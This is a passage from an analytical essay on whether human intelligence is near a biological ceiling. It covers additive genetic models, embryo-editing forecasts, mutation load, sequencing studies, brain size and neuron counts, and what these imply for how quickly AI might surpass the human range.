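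None of these breeders selected for anything like reasoning. A kernel can simply store more oil, but solving a hard problem requires many parts of the brain to work well together, so interactions might limit gains in intelligence sooner.

### How far the straight line goes

Within the normal range, the additive model fits human intelligence well. Hsu cites IQ correlations of 0.77 for identical twins who grew up apart and 0.38 for ordinary siblings who grew up apart. Siblings share about half of their varying genes, and their correlation is about half as large, as the model predicts. Polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect, also support the model. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that ability rose linearly with such a score across its whole range, with no significant curvature. People 3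 SD above the mean on the score had an advantage of 1 to 2 SD in cognitive and educational outcomes.

Hsu attributes this fit to the rarity of the variants, which makes interactions hard to detect. If two unfavourable variants each have a frequency of 0.1, only about 1% of people carry both, so their interaction adds little to the differences between people. But someone with 1,000 unfavourable variants carries nearly 500,000 such pairs. Weak interactions that all act in the same direction could therefore add up to a large effect if all 1,000 variants were removed, even though they are almost invisible in ordinary data.

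A made-up curve shows how easily this could happen. Let *x* be a person's position on the additive model, in genetic SDs, and suppose that the true result is

$$y = x - \frac{x^2}{40}$$

A person predicted to be at +3 on the additive model would actually be at about +2.8, a difference that would be hard to notice. The bend would account for only about 0.1% of the genetic variance. But the curve peaks at a predicted +20, where the true result is +10, and then falls. Someone with no unfavourable variants, predicted to be at +33, would be at only about +6. Nobody has shown that intelligence follows such a curve, but studies of ordinary people would have difficulty ruling it out.

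A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay on editing embryos for higher intelligence, suggested that many variants may act by adjusting general settings of the brain, each with a best value. If most people are below the best value of some setting, every variant that raises it will look favourable in the data. A few edits would bring it closer to that value, but hundreds could carry it well past.

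### The 2025 dispute over editing

*How to Make Superbabies* (2025) makes a more practical version of Hsu's argument. It claims that with a million genomes matched to IQ scores, 300 edits could give someone a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived. A later revision of the essay's statistical model raised the estimated gain for 500 edits from about 50 IQ points to about 85.

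Critics on the forum where the essay appeared objected mainly to the extrapolation. About 95% of people score between 70 and 130, so a model can fit the data very well and still be wrong about an IQ of 185. A defender of the essay pointed to the former basketball player Shawn Bradley, who is about 7 SD taller than average. Bradley does not have the pituitary disease behind many cases of extreme height, and seems to owe his height to a very large number of ordinary genetic variants. His height is evidence that additive effects can continue to +7 SD in a human trait. But he is one person, whom researchers chose because he was so tall, and a person can be extremely tall without every part of the body working unusually well.

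The critics also doubted the estimated effects. The largest estimates tend to be exaggerated by chance, so researchers have to shrink them, and the two sides disagreed about how much. A variant may also have no effect of its own but sit close on the chromosome to one that does. It would still be useful for prediction, because people usually inherit the two together, but editing it would achieve nothing. One critic guessed that about two thirds of the apparent effects were not causal.

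Most estimates of a variant's effect come from unrelated people, which introduces another source of error. A variant can look favourable in such data because parents who carry it also provide a better home, or because able people tend to have children with each other. Comparing siblings helps because chance decides which of a parent's two copies each child receives, so differences in siblings' variants are close to a natural experiment. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* notes that family-level influences on polygenic scores turn up most often for cognitive traits.

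Estimates of the shrinkage differ. In *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*, the link between a cognitive polygenic score and school achievement fell by more than a third when the researchers compared siblings. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, a commercial score kept about 88% of its power to predict results on a short reasoning test, though the company has not published its full method. The home may affect school achievement more than it affects reasoning scores, which could explain part of the difference. The 85-point forecast already includes a loss of about 18%. A loss of one third would reduce it to about 70 points, if the rest of the forecast were right.

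Veller and colleagues (2024) showed in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* that if a variant's effect differs between families, even a sibling study measures an average effect that may not apply to people in general. They still expect the resulting biases to be smaller than those in studies of unrelated people.

These problems weaken the editing forecasts much more than Hsu's ceiling. His calculation uses only the number of variants, and the corrected version adds their frequency and the heritability from twin studies. Both calculations concern which genomes are possible, so neither requires anyone to have identified a single variant correctly. An editor also has to know which changes to make.

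### What the favourable variants might cost

The biologist PZ Myers attacked Hsu's proposal in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016). He pointed out that Hsu's figure of 10,000 is about half the number of human genes and asked what else those genes do. He compared the proposal to a novice designing a car by choosing every part, including the seats and the steering, purely for speed. The car would be very fast, but nobody would want to drive it. Hsu's figure refers to variants, several of which can affect the same gene, but the objection still applies. One variant can affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, so a variant that improves one trait may worsen another.

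If a genetic variant raised intelligence enough to help people reproduce, and did no harm, natural selection should have spread it to everyone long ago. So if some people still lack a variant that raises intelligence, perhaps that variant has some disadvantage.

Scott Alexander thought this was Myers's best point but rejected it on the evidence. In *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor*, he noted that people with higher IQs tend to live longer, be taller and physically fitter, and have less heart disease. Some of these links seem to be genetic. One twin study attributed 95% of the connection between intelligence and lifespan to genes. If the variants that raise intelligence usually damaged the rest of the body, these correlations should be negative.

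Alexander offered several reasons why useful variants might not have spread. Some might help people who inherit one copy and harm those who inherit two. Others might have made our ancestors need more calories or resist infection less well, which would matter less to people with plenty of food and modern medicine. Many of the differences might also come from harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, in which case the healthy version of each gene would have no drawback.

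More recent work on siblings suggests that trade-offs exist but are small within the normal range. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings' genetic risks for various psychiatric conditions with their test results. At age 16, the sibling with more of the variants linked to autism scored higher, by about 0.1 SD for each SD of genetic risk. Higher genetic risk for schizophrenia and Tourette syndrome was associated with lower scores, but these links were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Removing the variants for one condition might therefore lower intelligence slightly, while removing those for another might raise it.

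Alexander conceded that harms that are small at an IQ of 150 might not be small at 300. He imagined ten genes that all protect the heart, each with a version that raises intelligence but gives up the protection. Someone with one of these versions still has nine protective genes, so studies of ordinary people would not find much harm, but someone with all ten versions has no protective genes left. Nearly everyone in existing studies is like a person with one or two of these versions, while Hsu's ideal genome has them all.

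The benefits of favourable variants could also stop adding up, even if the variants harm nothing else. If many of them work by enlarging the brain or increasing its energy supply, skull size and blood flow would limit their combined effect, and the last few hundred may add nothing.

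## Harmful mutations as a source of differences in intelligence

Alexander suggested that many of the differences in intelligence come from harmful mutations. If so, the favourable version of a gene is usually just the one that works. Almost everyone has the working version of any particular gene, but nobody has working versions of them all. Geneticists call the total harm from damaging variants in a person or population the mutational load. If this load explains much of the variation in intelligence, von Neumann may have had a brain of the ordinary design with unusually few faults.

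### How mutation and selection reach a balance

Each person starts life with about 70 new mutations, according to *Relating pathogenic loss-of-function mutations in humans to their evolutionary fitness costs* (Agarwal, Fuller and colleagues, 2023). About one in a thousand of these mutations stops a gene from working, so roughly one person in 14 has a newly broken gene. People have two copies of most genes, and the other copy usually still works.

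The geneticist Hermann Muller explained in 1950 why this damage builds up only to a certain level. He imagined a delivery company that buys two trucks a year, each of which lasts three years. The fleet grows to six trucks and stays at six, because from then on two trucks wear out every year. Harmful mutations also arrive at a steady rate, and each lasts until its carriers, who have slightly fewer surviving children than other people, leave no more descendants who carry it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had worked out the theory in the 1920s. At the balance point, the frequency *q* of broken copies of a gene is

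$$q \approx \frac{\mu}{hs}$$

Here *μ* is the chance that a working copy of a gene breaks in one generation. Having two broken copies reduces a person's expected number of surviving children by a fraction *s*. For a carrier with only one broken copy, the reduction is *hs*, where *h* is the one-copy reduction as a fraction of the two-copy reduction.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated *hs* for 17,318 genes from the DNA of about 56,000 people, and the median was 1.8%. Suppose a gene with the median *hs* breaks once in a million copies per generation. Then one copy in 18,000 will be broken, and about one person in 9,000 will carry a broken copy. Each broken copy will last 1/*hs* generations on average, or about 56. If *hs* were 1.8% for every gene, the average person would carry about four broken copies (56 divided by 14).

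The formula gives sensible answers for real genes. *Negative Selection on BRCA1 Susceptibility Alleles Sheds Light on the Population Genetics* applies it to BRCA1, a gene whose damaged versions greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. About one woman in 1,000 carries a damaged version, and data from Quebec suggest that this lowers carriers' reproductive success by 5.4%. New damage must then arise in about one birth in 20,000 to replace what selection removes, which is a plausible mutation rate for a single gene.

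If one working copy of a gene were always enough, *h* would be zero and broken copies would harm only people who inherited two. Doctors classify many disease genes as recessive, meaning that they follow this pattern. Judd, Spence and colleagues (2026), in *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects*, examined 796 such genes and found that broken copies of nearly all of them are rarer than this pattern would allow. Selection must also be acting on people with one broken copy, who often differ slightly from other people in ordinary bodily measurements. This matters for intelligence because most of the broken genes in healthy people are broken in only one copy.

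Marioni, Penke and colleagues (2014), in *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, explained why mutation load might especially affect intelligence. Intelligence is highly heritable, even though selection should have removed the genetic differences in a trait associated with good health and long life. Because intelligence depends on networks throughout the brain, mutations in a great many genes could affect it, and new harmful mutations might arise as fast as selection removes old ones.

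If so, everyone is less intelligent than the human design allows. Suppose the average person carries 100 variants that lower intelligence. The number will vary with an SD of about 10, and the chance of carrying none is about one in 10<sup>43</sup>. Someone 6 SD below the average count would still carry 40.

The figures for *hs* don't measure how much intelligence people lose to harmful mutations, because a broken gene may reduce the number of someone's children without affecting the brain, for example by damaging the heart. Researchers have had to look for the effect on test scores directly.

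### What the sequencing studies found

Marioni and colleagues studied two groups of Scots, born in 1921 and 1936, who took an intelligence test at age 11 and again in old age. They used a chip that checks DNA for a fixed list of known variants, and counted each person's rare protein-changing variants. The average was about 185, with a standard deviation of 17. They found no reliable association between this count and intelligence at either age.

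The two groups together contained only 1,496 people (the paper's abstract says 1,596, apparently by mistake), but that was probably enough to detect an effect if the count explained 1% of the differences in intelligence. The count itself is more likely to be the problem, because it gave the same weight to a variant that destroys a vital protein as to one that barely changes a protein, and the chip missed most variants that occur in only a few families.

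*A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 people of extremely high ability with 3,253 ordinary people from Minnesota. Everyone in the high-ability group had taken American college entrance tests at the age of 12 and scored in the top 1% of a group that was roughly the top 3% of the population. No single variant or gene was reliably more common in either group.

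The study describes the able group as having IQs above 170, which is much too high for the top 0.0003 of the population. On a bell curve, the cutoff for that group is +3.4 SD, or an IQ of about 151. Only about one person in 650,000 would have an IQ of 170 or higher. The higher figure comes from a formula that converts college entrance scores into IQs. The study is therefore a good test of whether people with IQs around 150 have unusual genes, but it provides little evidence about anyone at von Neumann's level.

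Spain and colleagues did find a hint that rare harmful mutations lower intelligence. Among 467 rare variants with at least a weak statistical link to ability, those more common in the able group outnumbered those more common in the other group by 3.4 to 1. Because the groups differed in size, chance alone would have produced a ratio of 6.4 to 1. So fewer rare variants were linked to high ability than expected by chance, which is consistent with rare variants usually doing harm. However, Spain and colleagues could not rule out that small differences in ancestry between the groups caused this.

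Clearer results came from much larger samples and from sequencing, which reads the DNA itself and so finds variants that no chip would include. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, studied 485,930 adults, most of them volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. People with more rare damaging variants had less schooling, slower reactions and lower scores on a short reasoning test. Chen and colleagues also identified eight individual genes in which variants that cut the protein short lowered at least one of these measures. Four of the eight had a clear effect on reasoning:

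| Gene | Carriers with a reasoning score | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| *KDM5B* | 79 | −0.55 SD |
| *ANKRD12* | 53 | −0.69 SD |
| *CACNA1A* | 29 | −0.82 SD |
| *RC3H2* | 16 | −1.13 SD |

Chance has probably exaggerated these differences somewhat, as it tends to with the largest estimates. They are still very large compared with the effects of the common variants Hsu had in mind. But only about one person in 900 carried a shortened version of any of the four genes, so repairing them would help almost no one.

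Six of the eight genes were also linked to other traits. Damage to *GIGYF1* was associated with type 2 diabetes, and damage to *KDM5B* with bipolar disorder and differences in grip strength and bone density. The same fault can harm both mind and body, which is the opposite of the trade-off Myers feared.

Some people who carry such variants have a diagnosed condition that could itself lower their scores. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded anyone with schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability. Among the remaining 76,783 people with enough test results, damage to genes that selection strongly protects was still associated with lower general ability.

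Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, followed 6,495 British children with IQ scores at 4, 8 and 16. They calculated each child's rare variant burden by adding up the child's rare damaging variants, giving more weight to those in genes that selection protects more strongly. At age 4, this burden explained 1.4% of the differences in IQ, compared with 0.35% for premature birth. The association weakened as the children grew up. For adults, Malawsky and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of the genome explain about 1% of the differences. The corresponding figure for common variants is about 20%.

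At age 4, a higher burden of broken genes lowered the 5th percentile of IQ 3.9 times as much as the 95th. By age 16, there was no detectable difference between the two effects. If that is right, having fewer broken genes would help able adults about as much as less able ones. The evidence on age is fairly thin, though, because only 1,012 children took the test at age 4, and Malawsky and colleagues had to estimate most of the scores at that age from other information about the children.

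Two further results fit the theory of mutation and selection. When Malawsky and colleagues controlled for the parents' genes in 958 families, the child's own burden of harmful variants still predicted IQ, so the home environment probably doesn't explain all of the association. Inherited harmful variants also explained about 3.5 times as much of the variation in IQ as new mutations did, as expected if most harmful variants last for many generations.

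Lars Penke, who worked on the Scottish study, later moved away from the idea that load explains ordinary differences in intelligence. In *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, Penke and Jokela (2016) suggested that evolution may have made the development of intelligence able to withstand most mutations. The larger studies show that it doesn't withstand all of them. But an effect that explains 1% of the variation and fades during childhood fits their view better than the idea that geniuses are people with few mutations.

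### What a clean genome would gain

A small share of the differences between people does not always mean a small total harm, because people who all carry about the same amount of damage will not differ much. Suppose that the average person carries *m* harmful variants and that each lowers intelligence by the same amount, *a* SDs. The number of variants has a variance of about *m*, so together they explain a share *v* = *ma*<sup>2</sup> of the variance in intelligence. Each one therefore costs √(*v*/*m*), and removing all of them would gain

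$$m \times \sqrt{\frac{v}{m}} = \sqrt{vm}$$

This is the formula for Hsu's model when the unfavourable versions are rare, scaled down because these variants explain only part of the variance. With *v* = 0.01, the estimate for adults, the results are:

| Harmful variants carried | Cost of each | Gain from removing all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 IQ points | 0.3 SD (5 points) |
| 100 | 0.15 IQ points | 1 SD (15 points) |
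| 1,000 | 0.05 IQ points | 3.2 SD (47 points) |

Nobody knows the right value of *m*. Marioni's count of 185 rare variants would give a gain of 1.4 SD if all of them were harmful, but many probably do nothing. The four broken genes per person in the earlier example would give only 0.2 SD, although that example left out variants that damage a protein without destroying it. A gain of 0.3 to 1 SD seems a reasonable guess for this class of variant. That would be a large change for a whole population, but it would raise an average person's IQ only to between 105 and 115.

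Real variants have unequal effects, as the four genes in Chen's study show, which lowers the gain for any given *v* and *m*. A few severe variants can account for most of the variance while adding little to the average person's load.

Correcting most of the estimate's omissions could raise it. It covers only the parts of the genome that code for proteins, which make up between 1 and 2% of the total, and current burden scores miss some of the damage even there. If rare variants elsewhere brought *v* up to 0.1 and *m* up to 1,000, the gain would be 10 SD. The estimate also leaves out harmful mutations that have replaced the healthy version throughout our species. Everyone carries these, so no comparison of test scores could detect them. Finally, the estimate assumes that the effects simply add up. Removing every fault could gain more than the formula implies if faults make one another worse,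 or less if the brain compensates for most of them.

The same figures imply that a low mutation load probably explains little of von Neumann's lead. If a group of variants explains a share *v* of the variance, it should account on average for the same share of a person's distance from the mean. With *v* = 0.01 and a guessed score of +6 SD, that is 0.06 SD, or about one IQ point out of 90. Even with *v* = 0.1, it is only nine points. Most of his genetic advantage probably came from common variants, so he was not almost free of genetic damage unless common variants are also largely harmful.

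### Claims that intelligence is declining

If selection limits the load of harmful mutations, weaker selection should let that load grow. Muller worried about this in 1950. In 2013 the geneticist Gerald Crabtree argued that human intelligence has already been declining for this reason. Michael Lynch, a former president of the Genetics Society of America, estimated in 2016 that physical and mental performance falls by about 1% per generation in countries where medicine protects people from the effects of harmful mutations.

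Crabtree assumed that a growing load of harmful mutations lowers intelligence and estimated how large the effect would be, rather than measuring a decline, so his work can't confirm Lynch's assumption. Lynch's figure of 1% relies partly on mice with a defect in DNA repair, which had smaller litters and more visible abnormalities over the generations. Those mice had an abnormally high mutation rate, whereas Lynch was concerned mainly with weaker selection, which by itself lets more individuals survive and reproduce.

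The 1% is also a decline in fitness, and no one knows how many IQ points that corresponds to. Fitness depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes used to kill children, but with insulin, people with the disease now have almost as many children as anyone else. A variant that contributes to diabetes is therefore much less harmful than it was, even though it can now become more common.

The basic theory is still sound, and over a very long time weaker selection would increase the load. Lynch considered a mutation whose selective disadvantage falls from 1% to 0.1%. Its frequency would eventually rise tenfold, but getting halfway there would take about 700 generations, or some 14,000 years. Applying the same change to the estimate above gives a rough figure for intelligence. The load would grow at first by about 0.9% per generation, and since it now lowers IQ by between 5 and 15 points, the loss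 would be between 0.04 and 0.14 points per generation. Average test scores rose by about three points per *decade* in many countries during the twentieth century, which would hide a genetic decline of this size. The decline would also move people only slightly further below the ceiling of the human design, without lowering the ceiling itself.

### Broken rocket cars

AI Impacts' comparison of people to machines with broken parts comes from Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). Grace was answering the claim that, because human brains are nearly identical, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range should need only a tiny improvement to pass the top.

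She imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Some can reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. A broken rocket car may need only an afternoon's repair, because it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car requires. The yard could therefore mislead someone who has just built a first car, with a top speed of two miles an hour, into expecting to reach hundreds of miles an hour soon. Going from the first cars to rocket cars took about two centuries.

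Grace thought that the most intelligent people might just be better examples of the same design. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the balance between mutation and selection will produce a wide range of ability whether better designs are easy or nearly impossible to find. In that case, we can't use the range to judge how hard it is to design a better mind.

One reader replied that minds far better than ours could still be possible. Grace agreed that AI far beyond human abilities was likely, but didn't see how the similarity of human brains supported this. Another reader suggested that a single design might allow a much wider range of intelligence than humans show, and that computers might quickly become better examples of their design. Grace answered that quick repairs are possible only when someone already has a good design and a broken copy of it. The most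 advanced AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, so it would be strange if it were full of easily fixed faults.

That answer covers repairs but not increases in size. Developers can add chips or train the same design for longer, so a machine might move a long way up the range of its design even if nothing in it was broken. How quickly AI systems have crossed the human range is a separate question, better judged from their performance than from either analogy.

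Grace wrote that knowing more about the sources of human variation might allow a stronger conclusion. Sequencing studies now provide some of that knowledge, but they only partly support her argument. Broken genes explain many severe intellectual disabilities but little of the difference between average and gifted people. Common variants explain far more of it, and it is still unclear how many of these are slight faults rather than harmless alternatives or trade-offs. If they are mostly alternatives, then von Neumann did differ from other people partly in design, though only through small adjustments. Even so, the range that small adjustments produce would not show how hard it is to make large ones. Grace's argument removes one reason to expect better designs to be easy, but it gives no reason to think they are impossible.

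### Long childhoods and changing goals

Something other than mutations could also limit human intelligence. *AI self-improvement is possible*, a 2023 essay by the blogger bhauth, compares two hypotheses. The first is that high intelligence requires so much genetic precision that ordinary mutation rates make it rare. The second is that a more intelligent brain is less likely to pursue its evolved goals, and that beyond some point this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of the extra ability.

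The second hypothesis starts from the length of human childhood. Children take longer than most young animals to learn even simple skills such as walking, although human reaction times are similar to those of other animals our size. Bhauth infers that the human brain develops in stages during these years, with simple systems helping to produce more complex ones. Each stage makes the brain more capable but also moves it further from its original goals. As a result, intelligent people may work on model trains or gravitational-wave detectors instead of having children.

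In a second essay, *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, bhauth rejected the mutation hypothesis because very intelligent people have such different minds. Some can't picture objects in three dimensions, for example, and others can't remember faces. If intelligence depended on genetic precision, bhauth argued, the most intelligent people should be similar. This objection is weak because precision might matter only for basic features that all good brains share, such as reliable connections between neurons, while other features vary. Bhauth considered this reply but gave no reason for dismissing it. The sequencing results are a better reason to doubt that rare mutations set the limit.

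The rival hypothesis also has little direct evidence. Bhauth suggests that safe, well-fed societies might have longer childhoods, higher intelligence and fewer births. He notes that some countries fit this description but doesn't claim this is the explanation. Better education and contraception could produce the same pattern.

A limit due to harmful mutations would not apply to machines, because computers can copy software exactly and correct errors. A tendency for goals to change as a mind improves itself might apply to them, and a comment on the second essay raised the possibility that this would hold AI near the human level. Another comment pointed out that a mind with a very different structure need not change in the same way. The limit that bhauth describes is on how much intelligence evolution would favour. A brain that lost interest in having children would fail by that standard but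 could still be far better than ours at solving problems.

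## Brain size and the costs of a better brain

Genes affect intelligence by building a brain, and the simplest way to improve a brain might be to make it larger. A human brain weighs about 1,460 grams and a chimpanzee's about 450. If tripling the size of an ape's brain produced a species that does science, tripling ours might produce minds as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. Difficult births, scarce food and the length of childhood may have kept our brains from evolving to be larger, but machines don't have these limits.

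This argument assumes that brain size accounts for most of the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing people with one another and by comparing species.

### Larger brains and test scores

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. The first MRI study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but most later studies found weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When it repeated the calculation with many different choices of studies and methods, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*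 (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.276 in British volunteers aged 44 to 81.

How much would a 10% larger brain help? The average volume in UK Biobank was 1,168 cm³, with an SD of 111 cm³. Some of that spread exists because men have larger brains than women, which the correlation leaves out, so the spread within one sex (roughly 91 cm³) is the better unit. A brain 10% larger than average has an extra 117 cm³, which predicts a gain of

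$$\frac{117}{91} \times 0.276 \times 15 \approx 5.3 \text{ IQ points}$$

Such a prediction does not show that the extra volume causes the extra points. Good nutrition might improve both. Intelligent people might also tend to marry people with large heads, so that their children inherit both traits even if neither affects the other. Comparing siblings rules out the marriage explanation. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.18 for brain volume among 1,022 people and 0.19 for head circumference in another sample of 2,698. Earlier sibling studies had found no such link, but each had fewer than 100 participants. At a correlation of 0.18, a 10% larger brain would add about 3.5 points.

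Genetic studies also test whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence, but variants that raise intelligence need not enlarge the brain. Lee and Morris (2025) review results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million times. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to intelligence, only 62% affected brain volume in the same direction. However, the first result weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a stand-in for the true cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

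The difference between the sexes also suggests that brain volume itself is not what matters. Men's brains are about 1.4 SD larger on average, which should give men an advantage of nearly six IQ points. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the average difference in intelligence is very small or zero, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

Brain size explains little of the gap between von Neumann and other people. At a correlation of 0.276 between brain size and intelligence, people six standard deviations above average in intelligence should have brains only about an eighth larger than average.

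Brain size doesn't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees in any simple way either. Extending the line for humans down to the size of a chimpanzee's brain predicts an IQ of about 63. Most people with an IQ of 63 can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee has learned to do. So either our brains differ from theirs in more than size, or large changes in size have effects that don't show up in small ones. The same line predicts that tripling the size of a human brain would add 106 points, but Cox and colleagues excluded brains more than 4 SD from the mean, so they had no data on brains more than about 40% larger than average.

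### Counting neurons

Elephants and most large whales have much larger brains than we do, so volume is a poor guide to intelligence across species. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a better guide. To count neurons, she and Roberto Lent developed a method in which researchers break down brain tissue into a uniform liquid of cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples, and use a stain to tell which came from neurons.

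Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used this method on a whale and compared the result with earlier counts:

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–9 billion (estimated) |
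| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

By this measure humans are well ahead of every other species in the table. An elephant has more neurons in total, about 257 billion compared with our 86 billion, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

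Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence because neurons vary in size across species. In most mammals, species with larger brains also have larger neurons, packed further apart, but in primates most neurons stay small. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling brain mass adds only about 60% more neurons in rodents, compared with about 100% more in monkeys. Larger bodies also need more brain tissue for routine work such as processing touch and moving muscles. A cow is no cleverer than a mouse, although its brain is more than 100 times the size.

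The whale counts are still disputed. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) counted neurons under a microscope in thin slices from ten long-finned pilot whales. Their paper, *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimates 37.2 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice the human figure in the table. The formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for whales gives about 3 billion for a closely related species. They argue that the microscope studies examined far too little tissue. One of those studies estimated 12.8 billion neurons in minke whales after counting at most 215 per brain.

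The fourfold difference between the counts is too large to come from small samples alone. Counting 200 neurons should produce a random error of about 7%, so one of the methods must have a systematic fault. The lower count is more likely to be right because it fits the pattern in cows, giraffes and other relatives of whales. But it comes from half of one whale's brain and relies on a stain that does not mark every type of neuron. If the higher count is right, whales have more cortical neurons than people but have produced no science, so the number of neurons can't be what sets us apart.

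Even the number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the usual figure of 86 billion comes from four men's brains. A later study of five women's brains found an average of 67 billion. The lightest of those five weighed 1,014 grams and had about as many neurons as any of the others. This counts against the idea that a larger human brain helps because it contains more neurons, though five brains are too few to settle the question.

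Evidence within other species is also mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* notes that guppies bred for brain size show the expected link between neuron count and ability, while laboratory mice do not.

Still, the best available counts suggest that people have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and that these are ordinary primate neurons. This makes it plausible that having more neurons helped make us more intelligent, and that even more would help further, though we can't infer from the counts how much.

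### What a larger brain costs

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body spends at rest. In newborns the share is 65%. The brain uses most of this energy even when a person isn't thinking hard. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports an estimate that demanding mental work uses only 5% more energy than rest.

Some of the reasons why human brains stopped growing no longer apply, even to humans. Other great apes use about 9% of their energy on their brains and may need eight hours a day to find enough food. Herculano-Houzel believes that our ancestors could support larger brains only after they learned to cook, because cooked food yields more calories. Finding enough food was a serious constraint then, but it hardly matters now. A brain that runs on 20 watts needs about 410 kilocalories a day, so one 10% larger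 would need an extra 41, less than half a banana. Caesarean sections have also made large heads less dangerous at birth.

Other costs would remain even if food were unlimited. Neurons communicate through axons, thin fibres that carry electrical pulses, and many axons have to be longer in a larger brain. Thicker axons carry pulses faster, but the speed is proportional only to the square root of the width, according to *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*. Doubling the width therefore makes a signal only 41% faster and, according to Scientific American, doubles the energy required.

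If a human brain tripled in volume and kept its shape, distances across it would increase by 44%. To keep delays the same, an axon without the fatty insulation called myelin would have to be 2.1 times as wide as well as 44% longer, so it would fill 6.2 times as much space. Long axons with myelin would need only about three times the space, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width. But that would leave no room for more of them, and the brain would have three times as many neurons to connect.

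Large brains cope by connecting most neurons only to their neighbours and having few long connections. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Scientific American that this is why larger brains have more specialised regions, which are not in themselves a sign of greater intelligence. But the few long connections seem important. People with more direct paths between brain regions tend to have higher IQs and better working memories, although one of the studies that found this had only 29 participants.

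The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks it very likely that adding neurons brings diminishing returns. The figures support him, but they don't imply a limit close to human intelligence. If a brain tripled in volume and its axons stayed the same width, signals would take 44% longer to cross it, and the energy needed per neuron would rise by 6–21% if the usual trend across mammals continued. Having three times as many neurons might well be worth the slower signals and extra energy.

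### How small a neuron can be

Smaller neurons would shorten the connections between them and fit more computation into the same skull, but very thin axons are unreliable. An axon produces a pulse by opening ion channels, tiny pores in its surface. Heat makes these channels open and close at random. In a thick axon these random changes mostly cancel out, but in a very thin one a single channel opening by chance can set off a false pulse.

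*Axon size matters* describes a model by Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin in which false pulses increased exponentially as axons became thinner. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons are already close to this width and produce about six false pulses a second. Slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* found that axons wider than 500 nanometres conduct pulses reliably.

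More channels make a neuron more reliable, but random noise falls only with the square root of their number. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* explains that a neuron needs four times as many channels, and the energy to run them, to double its signal-to-noise ratio. Natural selection seems to have favoured economy. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* cites a survey of 16 nerve tracts in five species, which suggests that axons carry information at the lowest acceptable rate because extra capacity would use too many resources. An engineer with plenty of energy could choose greater reliability and capacity instead.

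Only some of these limits apply to machines. Those set by ion channels, slow nerve pulses, skulls and food supplies apply only to animals. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a computer could be about that wide before a signal took as long to cross it.

But any information processor has to send signals over a distance, devote space to wiring and use more energy to make small parts reliable. Transistors also become unpredictable when they are so small that the position of a single atom matters. Engineers can respond by changing the material or starting over with a new design, while evolution can only modify the neurons that already exist.

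### Cannell's case for a plateau

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks the human brain is much closer to the limits than most writers on AI risk assume. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that signals in the brain use no more than about ten times the minimum energy possible for its wiring layout. He has also argued that human intelligence is near a plateau, for three main reasons.

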